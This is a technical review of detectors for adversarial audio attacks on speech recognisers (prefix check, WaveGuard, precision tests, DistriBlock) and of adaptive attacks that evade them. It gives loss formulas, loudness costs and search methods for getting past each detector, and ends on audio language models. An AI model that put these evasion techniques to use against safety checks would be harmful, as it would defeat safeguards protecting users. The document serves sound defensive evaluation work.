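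Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that temporal dependency protects the recogniser. The result is certainly another example of how easily these perturbations break. The second part's perturbation was fitted to a recogniser that started fresh at the cut, but in the joined clip the recogniser has already processed the first part. The attacker never optimised the joined clip, which is what the recogniser would receive, so the experiment shows that a poor attack fails. An attacker who knew the check would have no reason to work under either restriction.

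### Attacking the whole and the part together

The third attempt, the combination attack, is the obvious one. Write (x + δ)ₖ for the first k of the altered clip and tₖ for the start of the target phrase. The attacker looks for the δ that will

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · [ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ)].

The attacker adds one loss to the standard objective to make the recognizer transcribe the partial clip as the start of the target phrase. To prepare for several cut points, the attacker adds a loss for each.

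The table gives the AUC by WER. The rows show the cut points the attacker prepared for (k_A), and the columns show the cut point the defender used (k_D). In the last column, the defender draws k at random between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Attacker prepared for | k_D = 1/2 | k_D = 2/3 | k_D = 3/4 | Random k_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 2/3 | 0.932 | 0.611 | 0.956 | 0.879 |
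| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 |

In the designers' own tests, the AUC falls from 0.930 to 0.607 if the attacker knows that k is 1/2 and prepares for it. With 50 clips of each kind, the margin of error is about ±0.11, so the check may do no better than guessing. When the transcriptions are compared by CER, the AUC is 0.518. A fixed, published cut point therefore gives very little protection.

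If the defender instead cuts the clip at 2/3 of its length, the AUC is 0.957, about the same as for an attacker who hadn't prepared. The preparation works for the cut the attacker expected, but not for one a sixth of the clip later. This fits the idea that the clip produces the forced text only under conditions the attacker prepared for.

Yang and colleagues observe that the attack gets worse as the attacker prepares for more cut points, which is mostly true at the cuts already covered. At k = 1/2, for example, the AUC rises steadily from 0.607 to 0.736. The exception is k = 2/3, where the attacker did better after preparing for both 2/3 and 1/2 (0.536) than for 2/3 alone (0.611), though with so few clips this could be chance. Each added cut is another condition the perturbation must meet, and either the conditions are hard to meet together or the search stopped too soon. Yang and colleagues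 don't report how loud these perturbations were, or how often the whole clip still gave the exact target, so we can't tell which.

### Random cuts

Since preparation for one cut doesn't carry over to another, the defender can make the cut unpredictable. Yang and colleagues drew k at random and concluded that this version "appears to be robust in all cases".

Their own figures don't support this. In the last column of the table, the AUC falls from 0.889 to 0.734 as the attacker goes from one cut point to five. Even with only 50 clips of each kind, a drop that large is probably not due to chance. If benign and adversarial scores both followed bell curves of equal width, then at a false positive rate of 1% the check would catch about 27% of attacks with an AUC of 0.889 and about 7% with an AUC of 0.734. Real scores are less smooth, so these percentages are only rough guides.

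Against the attacker with five cut points, drawing k at random is no better than always using 1/2 (0.734 versus 0.736). Random cuts still help a defender who would otherwise publish a fixed k, because the attacker was able to push the score much lower against a fixed k, to between about 0.54 and 0.63. But this advantage shrinks with each cut point the attacker adds, and Yang and colleagues tested no more than five.

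The five points were also a poor choice for this purpose. All of them are at 1/2 or later, while half of the defender's random cuts come before 1/2. The last one, 5/6, is outside the defender's range. An attacker who spread five points evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 would probably have done better.

Yang and colleagues summarize adaptive attacks with the figure 0.873, which is for an attacker who also draws cut points at random. Surprisingly, this attacker did much worse than one with a few fixed points. The attacker may have prepared for a single wrong cut, which would fit the bottom row of the table. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker drew one cut for each clip or a new one at every step of the search. With one draw per clip, the attacker is only guessing the cut, and will usually be wrong.

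The right way to attack a randomised defence is to make a new random draw at every step, so that the perturbation gradually comes to work across the whole range of draws. Athalye and colleagues used this method against an image defence that randomly resized and padded each picture. The defence's designers had tested it with an attack prepared for a small set of fixed patterns, and had dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Their test left the classifier right on 32.8% of the images it originally got right. Athalye and colleagues reduced that figure to zero by averaging over new random draws. Dörr and colleagues applied the same idea to audio, using time shifts to make adversarial clips that survived almost any small delay.

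Yang and colleagues also give no baseline AUC for random cuts against an attacker who hasn't prepared. Early cuts leave very little text to compare, so that AUC might be lower than the 0.930 for a fixed cut at 1/2. Some of the gap between 0.930 and 0.889 could therefore come from the random cuts rather than the attacker.

### A stronger version of the same attack

Tramèr and colleagues chose the prefix check because it was the only defence outside image classification that they had seen at the three main machine-learning conferences. They thought the combination attack looked almost exactly right, and were puzzled that it didn't work better. The attack had no limit on loudness, so it should have fooled the detector every time. They were confident that the evaluation contained a mistake.

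Tramèr and colleagues first suspected the constant c, which gives both losses the same weight, because they would have expected a separate weight for each. But their own version worked with a single weight, so this wasn't the problem. They also suspected the program that Yang and colleagues had built on, Carlini and Wagner's code, which is difficult to debug and lowers the loudness limit each time the attack succeeds. If the program counted a success whenever the whole clip gave the target phrase, for example, it would keep lowering the limit before the partial clip's transcription was right. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't confirm the cause because Yang and colleagues had released the code for the check but not for the attacks on it.

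Tramèr and colleagues' own version differs in a few details. It lets the partial clip produce any amount of text, as long as that text matches the start of the target phrase. It takes the start from the target phrase rather than from the recogniser's current output, which changes during the search and would make the two losses conflict. It also lowers the loudness limit only when the whole clip's text is right and the partial clip's text matches exactly. To handle random cuts, it prepares for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at the same time. As they had hoped, this also covered the values in between.

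The attack produced the target phrase and evaded the random version of the check every time. An unlimited attack should achieve those rates, so the loudness of the perturbation is more informative. In a 16-bit recording, where samples can take 65,536 different values, the perturbation's median peak was 41 without the check and 46 with it, an increase of 12%, or about 1 dB. By Carlini and Wagner's estimate of 0.1 dB per character, making the target phrase ten characters longer would add about as much.

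This is the most damaging result for the prefix check. A clip whose partial text matches exactly gets a distance of zero, so it can't look more suspicious than any benign clip. If every adversarial clip scored zero, the AUC would be at most 0.5, and no threshold would help. The result also contradicts the claim about random cuts, because the attack was on the random version.

It also makes it less useful to keep k, or even the use of the check, secret. An attacker who merely suspects the check can prepare for several cut points with a perturbation about 1 dB louder. The three partial clips add 1.5 times the recording's length to each step of the search, so each step takes about two and a half times as much computation if computation is proportional to length.

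Tramèr and colleagues don't name the recogniser (probably DeepSpeech, given the code they discuss) or give the number of clips or their length. The length could matter because the spacing of the cut points depends on it. In a four-second clip, they are one second apart, which is two or three words. In a 30-second clip, they would be 7.5 seconds apart, and an attacker might need more cut points. Tramèr and colleagues used only the CER version of the check, although an exact match should pass the other versions too.

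They released the code for their attacks and contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. One group didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) accept the result and describe the check as ineffective, but they did not repeat the experiment. They add that many other defences for speech recognisers had not undergone a thorough adaptive test either.

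### Two later attacks

Two other groups got past the check in 2020. Both tried to change the property they thought it measured, and neither required the partial clip to have a particular transcription.

Zhang and colleagues scale the perturbation in proportion to the loudness of the speech, so the altered waveform keeps the shape of the original. In their printed examples, cutting the clip in half doesn't change the transcription of the part before the cut: "transfer to bob ten dollars" becomes "transfer to bob", and "please delete the last transaction record" becomes "please delete the last".

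The table gives the check's AUC for their clips. The last column is the LCP figure for the ordinary attack, for comparison.

| k | WER | CER | LCP ratio | LCP ratio, ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.609 | 0.806 |
| 2/3 | 0.770 | 0.700 | 0.885 | 0.826 |
| 3/4 | 0.573 | 0.510 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| 4/5 | 0.575 | 0.553 | 0.772 | 0.880 |
| 5/6 | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.766 | 0.858 |

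Using WER, the check does no better than guessing at k = 1/2 but reaches 0.770 at 2/3. Using LCP ratio at 2/3, it detects these clips better than it detects ordinary ones. A preserved waveform doesn't explain why the score jumps at 2/3, drops at 3/4 and jumps again at 5/6. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many clips they used for this test, so some of the variation may be noise.

Evading the check didn't make the attack easier to hear. In a small listening test with 20 volunteers and two original recordings, 30% and 35% noticed something abnormal in the clips that evaded the check, compared with 40% and 55% for the ordinary attack. Nobody heard the target phrase in either kind of clip.

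The comparison with the ordinary attack is weak because Zhang and colleagues copied that attack's AUCs from the 2018 tests on DeepSpeech, and its clips might also pass the check on Wav2letter+. Until someone runs both attacks on the same recogniser with the same recordings, the low AUCs show that clips with the proportional perturbation often pass, but not that the proportional perturbation is the reason.

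Liu and Ditzler also used DeepSpeech. They distinguish two ways to beat the check. An attacker can control the recogniser's internal states as well as its output, so that cutting the clip doesn't disrupt the text, or make the text depend so little on those states that losing them doesn't matter. Their attack takes the second approach. It favours perturbations in which the transcription depends on each frame's own sound, and penalises those that rely on the state passed back from the next frame.

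At k = 1/2, the check scored an AUC of 0.662 by WER and 0.622 by CER against these clips, compared with published figures of 0.936 and 0.916 for the ordinary attack. With 100 clips, the margin of error is about ±0.08, so the check still does somewhat better than chance.

Their examples show why some of these clips remain detectable. The table shows the results of applying the released code's formulas to their transcriptions at k = 1/2, along with the WER for an ordinary attack clip with the same target.

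| Whole text | Partial text | WER | CER | WER, ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello google | helg | 1/1 | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| this is an adversarial exampl | this is an adversai | 1/4 | 1/16 | 4/4 |
| hello google please cancel my medical appointment | helo google please cancel m | 2/5 | 2/23 | 2/2 |

The partial texts are now recognisable as the start of the phrase, with an occasional letter missing or wrong. Benign clips also have errors like these near the cut. The CER therefore drops almost to the level of benign speech, but the WER stays higher because a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Averaged over all the clips tested, the WER was still at least 0.2 above the benign figure. For the short phrase, the WER does not drop, because the partial text is one damaged word with either attack.

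The attack's perturbation was louder, averaging 30 dB below the speech compared with a quoted 45 dB for the ordinary attack, though the real difference is probably much smaller. Its output was also less accurate, with a CER of 0.09 against the target phrase, or about two and a half wrong letters in 27, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary attack. Less aggressive settings removed this loss of accuracy, but Liu and Ditzler give no AUC for them, so it is unclear whether an attacker has to choose between an exact phrase and a low chance of detection.

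Liu and Ditzler also copied the AUCs for the ordinary attack from the 2018 paper. This matters less than it does for Zhang and colleagues, because the recogniser and the collection of recordings are the same. It is still odd, since they had made their own ordinary clips and measured their error rates, and could have calculated the AUC from those.

Neither paper reports a test against random cuts. Liu and Ditzler's attack should still work fairly well against them, because it weakens the dependence on later sound throughout the clip instead of being tuned to particular cuts. Its error rates were lower than the ordinary attack's at most of the cut points they tried between 0.3 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues tested no cut earlier than 1/2, and their scores vary so much between cuts that the score for a random cut is hard to guess.

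Tramèr and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than either of the other two papers, despite the missing details. It covers the random version of the check, measures the undefended and defended cases in the same way, and shows an exact match with very little extra noise. The other two papers are useful mainly because they show that an attacker can also get past the check without any partial transcriptions.

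### Newer recognisers

All three attacks date from 2020, and at least two used recognisers that are now old. Pizarro and colleagues tested the prefix check on seven more recent recognisers and reported AUCs of 0.856 to 0.994, but the attacks in those tests weren't designed to evade it. Their adaptive attacks targeted their own detector, DistriBlock. The high scores therefore don't show that the prefix check has become harder to evade.

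The combined attack should work on most of these systems. It needs only a recogniser whose loss the attacker can calculate for both the whole clip and the partial one, and any recogniser that the standard attack can fool meets that condition. Whisper generates text one token at a time, so the attacker would optimise the audio so that the partial clip produces the first few tokens of the target phrase. Whisper also pads short clips, which adds computation but doesn't block the gradient.

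Attention connects the end of a clip directly to its beginning, so a cut might disturb the forced text more than it does in DeepSpeech, and the attacker might need more than 1 dB of extra loudness to preserve the text. Liu and Ditzler's method would need a new design for these recognisers, which pass no state from frame to frame. To measure the extra loudness, a tester would run the ordinary attack and the combined attack on the same clips, with cuts drawn at random, and report the median loudness of each attack and the share caught at a fixed false positive rate.

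## Other tests of whether a transcription is stable

The prefix check is one of a class of detectors called consistency tests. Each one changes something that shouldn't affect the words, transcribes the clip again and compares the results. This should expose an adversarial clip, which tends to work only under the conditions its maker prepared for. A defender can change the sound, the recogniser, or the precision of the recogniser's arithmetic.

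The same idea works outside speech recognition. Xiao and colleagues (2018) applied it to programs that label every part of a picture, checking whether overlapping patches get the same labels where they overlap. FraudWhistler (2024) distorts a recording in several ways and checks whether a speaker-recognition system's results stay stable.

Most of these tests keep the whole sentence, so they have more text to compare than the prefix check does, and they don't cut any words in half.

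### Changing the sound

In noise flooding, which Rajaratnam and Kalita proposed in 2018, the defender measures how much random noise it takes to change the recogniser's output. Adversarial clips usually need less. Rajaratnam and Kalita tested it only on a program that recognises ten single words. For *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues tested it on seven full recognisers and got AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93 against the Carlini and Wagner attack. The prefix check scored higher on five of the seven.

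Noise flooding's average AUC rose from 0.896 to 0.948 when the benign clips had background noise, while the prefix check's fell slightly. But noise flooding has to transcribe each clip many times. In *Precision-Varying Prediction*, Pizarro and colleagues found that it took an average of 7.36 seconds per clip, compared with 0.08 seconds for their own detector.

WaveGuard, the detector that Hussain and colleagues built, needs only two transcriptions, one of the clip and one of a processed copy. It flags the clip if the CER between them is above a threshold. They tried five kinds of processing:

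- Lowering the sampling rate from 16,000 to 6,000 samples per second, then restoring it.
- Rounding each sample to one of 64 levels.
- Filtering, which here means weakening the lowest and highest frequencies.
- Reducing the recording to a mel spectrogram, which records the energy in each pitch band at each moment, and rebuilding the sound from it.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC), which describes each 25-millisecond window by a filter modelled on the human vocal tract. The defender then rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through the filters.

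All five types of processing gave AUCs of 0.99 or 1.00 against the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, tested on 100 benign and 100 adversarial clips. Hussain and colleagues chose the strength of most of them by comparing AUCs against this same attack, so new clips might give slightly lower figures. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.97 against an untargeted attack that adds the same perturbation to every recording.

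Processing an adversarial clip sometimes restores the speaker's words. One such clip was transcribed as "hey google", but four of its five processed copies were transcribed as the original sentence, "this is no place for you". Partial clips more often produce a garbled version of the attacker's phrase, perhaps because cutting the clip leaves the early part of the perturbation intact.

Hussain and colleagues claim that WaveGuard detects attacks more accurately than earlier methods, including the prefix check, but they don't report a score for the prefix check on their clips. Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.936 for the prefix check with the same recogniser, attack and speech collection, but on different recordings and half as many. The comparison is therefore indirect, but WaveGuard is probably better against an unprepared attacker.

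### Evading WaveGuard

To evade WaveGuard, an attacker can use almost the same method as the combination attack on the prefix check. Write g(x + δ) for the processed copy of the altered clip. The attacker looks for the δ that will

minimise ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t), with the peak loudness of δ held below a limit.

The recogniser then has to transcribe both the clip and its processed copy as the target phrase. The table shows how loud the perturbation was when this attack brought the AUC below 0.5. The peaks are on the 16-bit scale, and the third column compares each perturbation with the one that fooled the undefended recogniser.

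| Processing | Mean peak of the perturbation | Extra loudness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – | – |
| Filtering | 92 | 1.2 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 215 | 8.6 dB | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | 12.6 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | 2,167 | 28.6 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel spectrogram | 2,461 | 30.2 dB | 0.48 |

Filtering is about as easy to evade as the prefix check, which Tramèr and colleagues evaded with about 1 dB of extra loudness. The mel spectrogram and LPC tests are much harder to evade. They still had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.94 when the perturbation's peak was limited to 500. The perturbations that did evade them peaked at about a sixth of the speech's peak amplitude, so people would probably hear them.

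A better search might find quieter perturbations, so the table doesn't give the minimum an attacker needs. Hussain and colleagues' work on LPC shows how much the search matters. They first calculated gradients as if LPC left the sound unchanged, and the attack failed, with an AUC of 1.0 even when the perturbation was louder than the speech. When they calculated gradients through the LPC steps, the attack defeated the detector at a peak of 2,167.

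### Changing the recogniser

MVP-EARS sends the same clip to several recognisers and compares their transcriptions. This should catch most ordinary targeted attacks, because a perturbation made for one recogniser rarely works on another. Pizarro and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between eight pairs of recognisers for *DistriBlock*. When they gave adversarial clips made for one recogniser in a pair to the other, the WER against the target phrase was 99% to 106%, so the second recogniser produced almost none of the target phrase.

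However, some attackers target several recognisers at once, as Fang and colleagues did with four commercial services. A defender comparing those services would have got the attacker's text from all four. Running several recognisers also takes more computation, and their transcriptions of ordinary speech can differ.

Logit noising needs only one recogniser. The defender adds random noise to the recogniser's logits, the raw scores it calculates before turning them into probabilities, and checks whether the decoded text changes. Unlike the prefix check, this requires access to the recogniser's internal scores.

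*Precision-Varying Prediction* describes a test that changes only the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Neural networks can use 32-bit numbers or faster, less precise 16-bit ones. Pizarro and colleagues transcribed each clip using one 32-bit format (FP32) and two 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16). The score is the average WER over the three pairs of transcriptions. If two formats give "open the door" and the third gives "open a door", the WERs are 0, 1/3 and 1/3, so the score is 2/9.

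Changing the floating-point format is enough to damage many attacks. When a wav2vec recogniser was trained and attacked in FP32, all 100 adversarial clips produced their exact targets in that format, but 28 failed to do so in FP16 and 83 in BF16. Most of the forced words still appeared, with a WER against the target of only 6% in FP16 and 26% in BF16. On benign speech, this recogniser's WER stayed at about 2% in all three formats, but another recogniser's rose from 2.9% to 5.8% when it switched from FP16 to BF16.

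### A direct comparison from 2026

Pizarro and colleagues compared their precision test with the prefix check, noise flooding and DistriBlock, which measures the recogniser's uncertainty. They trained four kinds of recogniser in each of the three number formats and attacked them with the Carlini and Wagner attack and its masked version. The table gives the range of AUCs across the three formats.

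| Recogniser | Prefix check | Precision test | Noise flooding | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 0.93–0.94 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent, with attention | 0.81–0.83 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.85–0.91 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.91–0.96 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.94–0.99 |

The prefix check scored higher than the newer precision test in eight of the 12 cases, and its average AUC was 0.90 compared with 0.87. It did worst on the recurrent recogniser, as it had in the earlier tests for *DistriBlock*. On two of the three versions of Whisper, it scored 0.01 higher than DistriBlock, a difference too small to mean much.

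These figures somewhat overstate how well the prefix check works because they leave out utterances of one or two words. The precision test has no minimum length. It also works with text alone, though the defender must be able to choose the number format.

An attacker can defeat the precision test by preparing for all three formats. On three German wav2vec recognisers, this lowered the test's AUC from 0.86–0.94 to 0.47–0.48. The resulting clips were only 1.0 to 2.4 dB noisier than ordinary attack clips, measured by segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech and the noise in short pieces and averages the results.

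Evading the precision test took more noise when it was combined with DistriBlock. The combination that took the most noise to evade measures the recogniser's uncertainty in all three formats. The attacker still reduced its AUC to about 0.5, but the clips were 16 to 20 dB noisier than ordinary attack clips. These adaptive attacks ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary attack, so a longer search might have needed less noise.

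### DistriBlock and uncertainty from a single pass

DistriBlock transcribes the clip once and measures how certain the recogniser was, rather than comparing transcriptions. At each step, a recogniser assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The vocabularies in these tests ranged from 32 to 21,128 tokens. Pizarro and colleagues expected an attack to leave the recogniser less certain, even when it output exactly the text the attacker wanted.

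They calculated six quantities at each step. Three are simply the median, the highest and the lowest of the probabilities. The fourth is the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Suppose there are four tokens. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17, using natural logarithms. If all four are 0.25, it reaches its maximum of 1.39.

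The last two quantities measure how much the probabilities change from one step to the next. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where q holds the probabilities at the next step. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetrical version that compares p and q with their average. Speech changes slowly relative to the length of a step, so Pizarro and colleagues expected the probabilities to jump more in adversarial clips.

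The detector takes the mean, median, maximum or minimum of each quantity across all steps, which gives 24 possible scores for the six quantities. The simplest version of DistriBlock uses one of these scores, with a threshold set by a bell curve fitted to benign clips. Other versions take a majority vote of three to nine such detectors, or feed all 24 scores into a small neural network trained on 80 benign and 80 adversarial clips.

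For each of the seven recognisers, Pizarro and colleagues used 100 benign clips and 100 adversarial clips made from them. They used another 100 clips of each kind to choose scores and thresholds.

The best single score was the median token probability, averaged over the clip, which had an average AUC of 0.989 against the Carlini and Wagner attack. Mean entropy did almost as well. Pizarro and colleagues were surprised by the median's success and don't explain it. The median may work because a confident recogniser gives almost no probability to most tokens, so even a little uncertainty raises it.

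Measures of change between neighbouring steps, which are close to what the name "temporal dependency" suggests, identified these attacks much less reliably than uncertainty did. When Pizarro and colleagues ranked all the scores, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence had an AUC of 0.67.

A single pass has practical advantages. DistriBlock added about 20 milliseconds per clip, and its AUC didn't fall on utterances of only a few words, although the sample of these was small. DistriBlock's main disadvantage is that it needs the probabilities of all the tokens, while the prefix check needs only text.

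### The prefix check on clean and noisy speech

Pizarro and colleagues also tested the prefix check after adding background noise to the benign clips. The table shows the check's results against the Carlini and Wagner attack. The last two columns give results on clean speech at the threshold chosen for each recogniser.

| Recogniser | AUC, clean | AUC, noisy | Attacks caught | Benign clips flagged |
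|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 0.856 | 0.824 | 91 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| LSTM, English | 0.970 | 0.969 | 99 of 100 | 34 of 99 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 0.910 | 0.885 | 93 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 0.994 | 0.982 | 100 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| wav2vec, German | 0.984 | 0.956 | 100 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 0.983 | 0.979 | 98 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
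| Transformer, English | 0.977 | 0.935 | 94 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

The last two columns correct the table under "From AUC to a working threshold", which used the labels in *DistriBlock* as given. The paper appears to use "true positives" for benign clips that pass, not attacks that the detector catches. For the English LSTM with a language model, this number is 70 for all five attacks but falls to 67 when the benign clips are noisy, whereas a count of attacks caught would change with the attack and not with the benign clips.

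The correction makes the prefix check look better at catching attacks but much worse at avoiding false alarms. On four of the seven recognisers, it flagged about a third of benign clips. The German wav2vec recogniser and the Mandarin transformer still differ greatly despite their similar AUCs, but in false alarms (4 and 36) rather than attacks caught (100 and 98). A language model also no longer appears to cause more false alarms, since the check flagged 30 of 100 benign clips on the English LSTM with one and 34 of 99 without.

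The threshold partly explains the high false alarm rates. With the labels read this way, Pizarro and colleagues aimed to miss at most 1% of attacks and required only half of the benign clips to pass. A defender could choose a threshold that raises fewer false alarms, but the published counts don't show how many attacks the check would then catch. DistriBlock's best single score also had a high false alarm rate on some recognisers, flagging between 0 and 33 of the 100 benign clips depending on the recogniser.

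The prefix check was most robust to noise on the two Mandarin recognisers, where its AUC stayed near 0.98. DistriBlock's best single score fell to 0.957 on both. But the noise was also weakest relative to the speech there: averaged over short segments, it was about 5 dB below the Mandarin speech, about 3 dB above the German and 4 dB above the Italian. The results therefore don't show that the check works better on Mandarin itself.

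### Untargeted attacks on the same recognisers

Neither detector did as well against untargeted attacks. The table gives each detector's average AUC over the seven recognisers, using DistriBlock's best single score.

| Attack | Prefix check | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.743 | 0.866 |
| Genetic | 0.550 | 0.597 |
| Kenansville | 0.783 | 0.898 |

Projected gradient descent uses the recogniser's gradients to make the transcription as wrong as possible. The genetic attack makes random changes and keeps those that work best. It caused the fewest transcription errors, with WERs of 18% to 44%, which may be why both detectors had trouble detecting it.

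The prefix check did much better against Kenansville clips here than in Abdullah and colleagues' test on Google's recogniser, where its AUC was 0.527. The strength of the attack may explain the difference. Pizarro and colleagues used a fixed, strong setting that removed a signal whose peak was nearly half that of the speech, rather than removing as little sound as possible. At that level, the transcription may become unstable as well as wrong, and the prefix check can detect that instability.

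### How much noise it takes to evade DistriBlock

An attacker who knows about DistriBlock can add its score to the objective. If L is the usual objective, s is the clip's score and s̄ is the average score of benign clips, the attacker will

minimise (1 − α) · L + α · |s̄ − s|.

With α = 0.3, Pizarro and colleagues reduced the single-score detector's accuracy to between 36% and 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Almost every clip still produced its exact target phrase, but the perturbations were 19 to 40 dB louder than in the ordinary attack. Their peak amplitude was 9 to 100 times as high, and people would probably notice them.

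Other results in the same paper suggest that evasion can require much less noise. In one variant, the attacker tried to match two scores at once. On the Mandarin wav2vec recogniser, this lowered a single-score detector's AUC to 0.52 with 1.5 dB of extra loudness. On two other recognisers, the AUC fell to 0.44 with 9 dB and to 0.53 with 14 dB. The variant worked less well on the remaining four, where the AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

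Pizarro and colleagues report a similar result in the 2026 precision paper, where they attacked a version of DistriBlock that uses mean entropy, on German wav2vec recognisers. The detector's AUC fell from about 0.96 to about 0.69, with clips only 4 to 5 dB noisier than ordinary attack clips. The attack made the detector much less useful without defeating it completely, and it didn't need the very loud noise of the earlier test.

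For the noisiest adaptive clips, *DistriBlock* proposes a consistency test as a second defence. The defender filters out noise and compares the transcriptions before and after. This separated adaptive clips from clean benign ones with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%, depending on which version of DistriBlock the clips were made to evade. However, the attacker hadn't prepared for the filtering. Hussain and colleagues defeated a simpler filter by including it in their attack, which took 1.2 dB of extra loudness. Pizarro and colleagues didn't test whether the same approach would defeat their filter.

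### Audio language models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the prefix check, or any similar partial-clip comparison, on an audio language model. The check doesn't transfer directly, because a model's answer to part of a question needn't be part of its answer to the whole question. If someone asks "what is the capital of France", the model might answer "Paris". If it hears only "what is the", it might ask the person to finish the question. The two responses have no words in common, so the WER is 1/1, even though nobody has altered the recording.

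A defender could instead run the check on the model's own transcriptions of the speech. But an attacker might force a harmful answer without changing the transcription, and the check would miss it. The defender could also send the recording to a separate speech recogniser, but this would test whether the attack fools that recogniser, not the language model.

Tests that keep the whole recording should be easier to adapt, because the question stays the same. They would still need a different way to compare outputs, since "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equally good answers but the WER between them is high. A system that acts on requests could compare the proposed actions instead, such as which door to unlock or whom to pay. It would also need to limit random variation in the model's answers, or benign requests could fail the test.
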